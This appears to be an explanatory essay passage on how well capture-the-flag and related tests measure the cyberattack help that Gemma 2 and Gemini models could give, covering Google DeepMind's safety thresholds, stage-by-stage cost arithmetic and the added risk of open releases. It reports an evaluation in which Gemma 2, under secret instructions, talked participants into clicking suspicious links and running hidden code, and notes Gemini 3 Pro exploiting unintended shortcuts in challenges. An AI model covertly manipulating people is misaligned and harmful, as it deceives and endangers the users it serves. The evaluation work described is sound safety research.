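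The closest thing to an outside cybersecurity test of Gemma 2 covers only the smaller models and involves no hacking. *CyberPal.AI* (2024) describes retraining the models on security instructions, then testing them on security tasks such as classifying threats and summarising reports. Retraining raised the 2B model's average score from 48.6 to 68.6 and the 9B model's from 56.3 to 74.3, so the retrained 2B model beat the original 9B model. However, the researchers had designed the tasks to match the training, so some of the improvement comes from familiarity with the format. The results make it plausible that Gemma 2 27B would also learn from security training, but they measure knowledge about attacks rather than the ability to carry one out.

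Together, these measurements make it likely that a determined user could get Gemma 2 27B to score well above 34 on the easy suite. They give much less reason to expect a similar improvement on the hard suite. Even after retraining, Qwen3-32B failed about nine in ten of the university-level challenges and more than eight in ten of the professional ones, although before retraining it had already scored higher on InterCode-CTF than Gemma 2 did in DeepMind's test.

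## What capture-the-flag scores say about help to attackers

Even if neither better tools nor retraining could have raised Gemma 2's scores, the scores alone would not show that the model gives attackers little help. The obvious argument for that claim is that Gemma 2 solved only one of the 26 harder challenges, so it can't carry out a serious attack alone, and therefore an attacker gains little by having it.

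DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5* argues that poor performance on the three suites rules out the ability to automate attacks fully, but not uplift, because a model could still speed people up in phases of an attack that the suites don't cover.

At the time, the company's Frontier Safety Framework had a separate threshold for each. It calls such thresholds critical capability levels (CCLs), levels of ability at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. A model reaches Cyber Autonomy Level 1 if someone could use it to drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly secured organizations, for example by automating them. It reaches Cyber Uplift Level 1 if its help with high-impact attacks cuts their overall cost by "an order of magnitude or more".

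A low score is good evidence that a model can't fully automate an attack, because an attack without human help fails as soon as the model gets stuck on a necessary step. A person working with the model can get it past that step. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 search a disk image, it failed on its own but succeeded with one hint. CTF scoring also gives no credit for partial progress, which might still save a person hours.

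CTF scores don't measure some skills that are useful to attackers, such as persuasion. In one of the Gemma Team's experiments, people chatted with Gemma 2 believing it was a learning assistant, while it had secret instructions to talk them into something. It got 34% of them to click a suspicious link and 11% to run code whose function was hidden. The team thinks the trusted setting of a paid online study probably explains much of this, so the rates may not carry over to real phishing. Still, a model could help a criminal write convincing messages even if it can't solve any Hack The Box challenges.

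### What each stage of an attack costs

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, start from the economics of attacks. The main danger they see is that AI will make cheap the parts that have so far taken scarce expertise or months of work. They divide an attack into seven stages, following a standard model from the defense company Lockheed Martin:

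1. Reconnaissance: learning about the target.
2. Weaponization: preparing the malicious software or other means of attack.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target, for example by email.
4. Exploitation: using a flaw to gain access.
5. Installation: securing a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: directing the compromised machines from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: stealing data, or whatever else the attacker came to do.

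The Google DeepMind researchers analyzed over 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Attackers had asked for help with researching published vulnerabilities, adding encryption to malware, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive and picking out sensitive documents from large collections. In most of these examples, a person runs the attack and gives the model one piece of it, so a model can provide uplift even if it couldn't do the rest.

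One of the main sources for the records is the use of Gemini by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries, which Google can see because Gemini runs on its computers. Google can't see this kind of use when someone runs Gemma 2 on their own machine, which leaves a gap in the records.

Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks through previously unknown flaws, based on how common and damaging they are and how much AI might help. They then used data on past breaches and experts' estimates of relative costs to look for bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest or most expensive for attackers. They concede that putting numbers on these costs is subjective.

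A simple formula shows why the bottlenecks matter. If stage $i$ costs $c_i$ and a model saves a fraction $r_i$ of that, the overall saving is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i c_i r_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

A tenfold reduction in cost requires $S \geq 0.9$. If reconnaissance makes up a tenth of the cost, a model that makes it free saves only 10%. If exploitation makes up a fifth of the cost and the model saves nothing there, the total cost can fall by at most a factor of five, even if the model makes everything else free.

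So failure on exploitation challenges could show that a model falls short of DeepMind's uplift threshold only if we knew exploitation's share of an attack's cost, and also knew that a model that fails on its own saves a person no time. We can't learn either from Gemma 2's scores.

For their own tests, Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 challenges aimed at the bottlenecks from the private library of Pattern Labs, an outside company. Because nobody has published them, a model is unlikely to have seen the flags in training. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of the 50. It got both of the warm-up tasks, 4 of 8 easy challenges, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success also varied by skill:

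| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden) | 40% |
| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

These percentages fit counts of 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which add up to 11 of 50. If those are the real counts, a gap as wide as that between the top and bottom rows would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The sets may also have differed in difficulty, so the ranking is tentative. The team suggests that staying hidden depends less on typing long sequences of commands without error, which the model often failed to do.

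Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that current AI mostly adds speed and scale. They also say existing tests focus on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglect skills like evading detection, where AI shows significant potential. If the same is true of weaker models, Gemma 2's CTF scores may not measure some of the things it does best.

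### The key skills benchmark

DeepMind's key skills benchmark grew out of this work. In 2025 it had 48 challenges, apparently the same set without the two warm-up tasks. They cover reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and operational security.

DeepMind treats the benchmark as a proxy for uplift, even though the model works alone, because an attacker can hand over any task the model can do by itself. A high score is therefore fairly direct evidence that the model can help attackers, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't, since it may still save them time on tasks it can't finish.

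Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges, passing DeepMind's alert threshold for uplift. DeepMind sets alert thresholds well below the CCLs so that if a model stays under one, its successor is unlikely to reach the CCL before the next regular tests. DeepMind judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the CCL, because it still struggled with many of the hard challenges, but thought a new version might reach it within months.

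The same model solved only 1 of the 13 Hack The Box challenges, although DeepMind says both sets are at the level of an experienced professional. The result on the newer benchmark would have been hard to predict from that score alone.

By November 2025 the score on the hard challenges had risen to 11 out of 12 with Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Some of the rise may come from the test setup, since Gemini 3 Pro could search the web and had up to 200 attempts at a challenge, compared with at most 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut the designers hadn't intended on two of the 11. Experts who read the transcripts thought it could probably have solved both properly, so Google counted them.

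Google had expected the benchmark to become too easy for models, and had worked with the same outside company to develop 13 harder challenges that simulate complete attacks. In one example from Google, the model has to scout the target, exploit a vulnerability, map the network behind it and then exploit something else. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13, and Google took these preliminary results as confirmation that the model was still below the CCL.

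### High scores can mislead too

The gap between 11 out of 12 and zero out of 13 supports the common criticism that CTFs make models look more dangerous than they are. Rodriguez and colleagues mention the simplified scenarios, such as a single target in place of a company's whole network. The solver also knows that a solution exists, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks on a system with no usable flaw. In most CTFs nobody is watching for intruders, so a failed attempt has no consequences, though some of the Pattern Labs challenges require the model to avoid detection.

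If Gemini 3 Pro had an 11 in 12 chance of getting through any given stage, it would complete a four-stage attack about 70% of the time, or around nine of the 13. It completed fewer, perhaps because the new stages are harder. Another reason is that the score of 11 out of 12 counts challenges solved at least once in many attempts, while a long attack requires several successes in a row.

But the same arithmetic shows that a model can score zero on complete attacks and still be very useful to an attacker. Suppose a model gets through each of four stages on one attempt in ten. Working alone, it completes the whole attack once in 10,000 runs, so it has only a 2% chance of succeeding in 200 runs. An attacker using the model needs about ten attempts per stage, or 40 in total, if they can tell when a stage has worked and restart from there. That assumes failed attempts have no consequences, which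 wouldn't be true on a network where they set off alarms.

This is a problem for Google's decision on Gemini 3 Pro. Google's new challenges are more realistic than the old suites, and its experts reviewed all the results before deciding. But Google used the model's failure to complete attacks on its own, which is evidence about autonomy, to decide whether the model gives attackers uplift.

By then, Google had also changed its definition of Cyber Uplift Level 1. Instead of requiring a tenfold cut in cost, the new definition required a model to give enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". To interpret the scores, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, asking experts what each stage had cost and estimating how much of it AI might automate. The new definition is closer to what matters, but it's harder to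 say what test result would meet it. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI developers, acknowledges the general difficulty.

In a footnote to the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google says it has retired its other cybersecurity tests because they "add little signal" beyond the key skills benchmark. The retired tests include the three suites it used on Gemma 2. By then each suite was either too easy or too hard to show progress between Gemini models, but Gemma 2 had scored near the middle of the range on the easy suite, so that suite was still informative about a model of its ability. Of the two cyber thresholds, DeepMind had considered the old suites relevant only to the autonomy CCL, which the Gemini 3 Pro results table no longer lists.

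### Gemini's status in 2026

Google's assessments became less reassuring in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the alert threshold but did not reach the CCL, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks AI companies' policies. In October, Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a more capable model. Google writes in the executive summary, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several thresholds, including Cyber Uplift Level 1. "Unmitigated" means without Google's added safeguards.

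Google's word "approaching" is hard to interpret. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google says it labels a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" if it can't exclude the possibility that the model has reached a CCL. The sentence about Argon makes a weaker claim than that. But the alert threshold was already meant to detect models approaching the CCL, and Gemini models had been passing it since 2.5 Pro, so Google presumably means something stronger than it did before.

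### Comparing people with and without a model

The direct way to measure uplift is to give people the same targets, let a randomly chosen half use the model, and compare how far each group gets and how long it takes. A trial needs roughly 90 people in each group to reliably detect, say, a rise from 30% to 50% in the share who break in.

Rodriguez and colleagues list uplift studies as an established kind of safety test. Their example is Meta's CyberSecEval 3, in which human operators used a language model as a "copilot". They note that it covered more attack phases than narrower benchmarks, but still a limited range.

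Google has used evidence of this kind in biology. For Gemini 3 Pro, it considered preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared two groups of novices doing laboratory work, one using language models (including Gemini 2.5 Pro) and the other using only the internet. Google says it did so because scores on model tests are often very uncertain proxies for real harm.

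The report's cybersecurity section describes no such trial. Outside testers did compare Gemini 3 Pro with human baselines and found it faster at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering, though it had more difficulty with hard ones. Their comparison doesn't measure how much better a person does with the model's help.

The Gemma Team's charity experiment shows why a comparison group matters. A separate group was asked to donate without talking to a chatbot first, and their donations did not differ significantly from those of people who had talked to Gemma 2. The hacking tests had no human participants, so they can't show whether people do better with Gemma 2 than without it.

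### Whether releasing Gemma 2 added risk

Google's argument for the release, that larger and more powerful open models already existed, is a claim about added risk. If Gemma 2 gives some attacker an amount of help $u_G$, and the best model they could otherwise use gives $u_A$, then the release adds roughly

$$\max(0,\; u_G - u_A).$$

Gemma 2 adds little to an attacker's abilities if it is little help or if the alternatives are about as good. The CTF scores are weak evidence of how much Gemma 2 helps ($u_G$). Google's argument depends on how much the alternatives help ($u_A$), and the scores are almost no evidence about that. The only other open model in the results is CodeGemma, which did worse. A proper test would have run the larger open models on the same challenges.

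Some indirect evidence suggests that stronger alternatives to Gemma 2 existed. In the Chatbot Arena ratings that the Gemma Team published, Meta's open Llama 3.1 models scored 1262 (405 billion parameters) and 1244 (70 billion), compared with 1218 for Gemma 2 27B. But the comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro showed that these ratings are a poor guide to gaps in hacking ability.

A much better model is an alternative to Gemma 2 only for people who can run it. A 405-billion-parameter model needs far more memory than one with 27 billion and costs more to retrain. Well-funded groups can rent the hardware, so Gemma 2 probably added little for them. That argument is weaker for someone with one good desktop computer, whose alternatives are other models of about Gemma 2's size. It would therefore be useful to know the total extra help Gemma 2 gave to everyone likely to misuse it, but Google published no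 such estimate.

Relying on this argument repeatedly is also a problem, because each open release becomes an alternative that the next developer can point to. A series of releases could each add very little risk while the total grows a lot. The baseline also moves quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Models managed only apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 but began completing expert-level ones in 2025, according to the same report.

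Google can choose who gets access to a closed model. In October 2026, it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for software engineering and security, and limited early access to a group of cyber defenders, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026). It plans to refine the safeguards before a wider release. With open weights, defenders and attackers get the model at the same time, so the effect on overall risk also depends on which group uses it better.

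As evidence from actual use, the Gemma Team said it had received no reports of anyone using the earlier Gemma models maliciously. This is mildly reassuring, but Google would probably hear about misuse only if a victim or investigator traced an attack back to Gemma.
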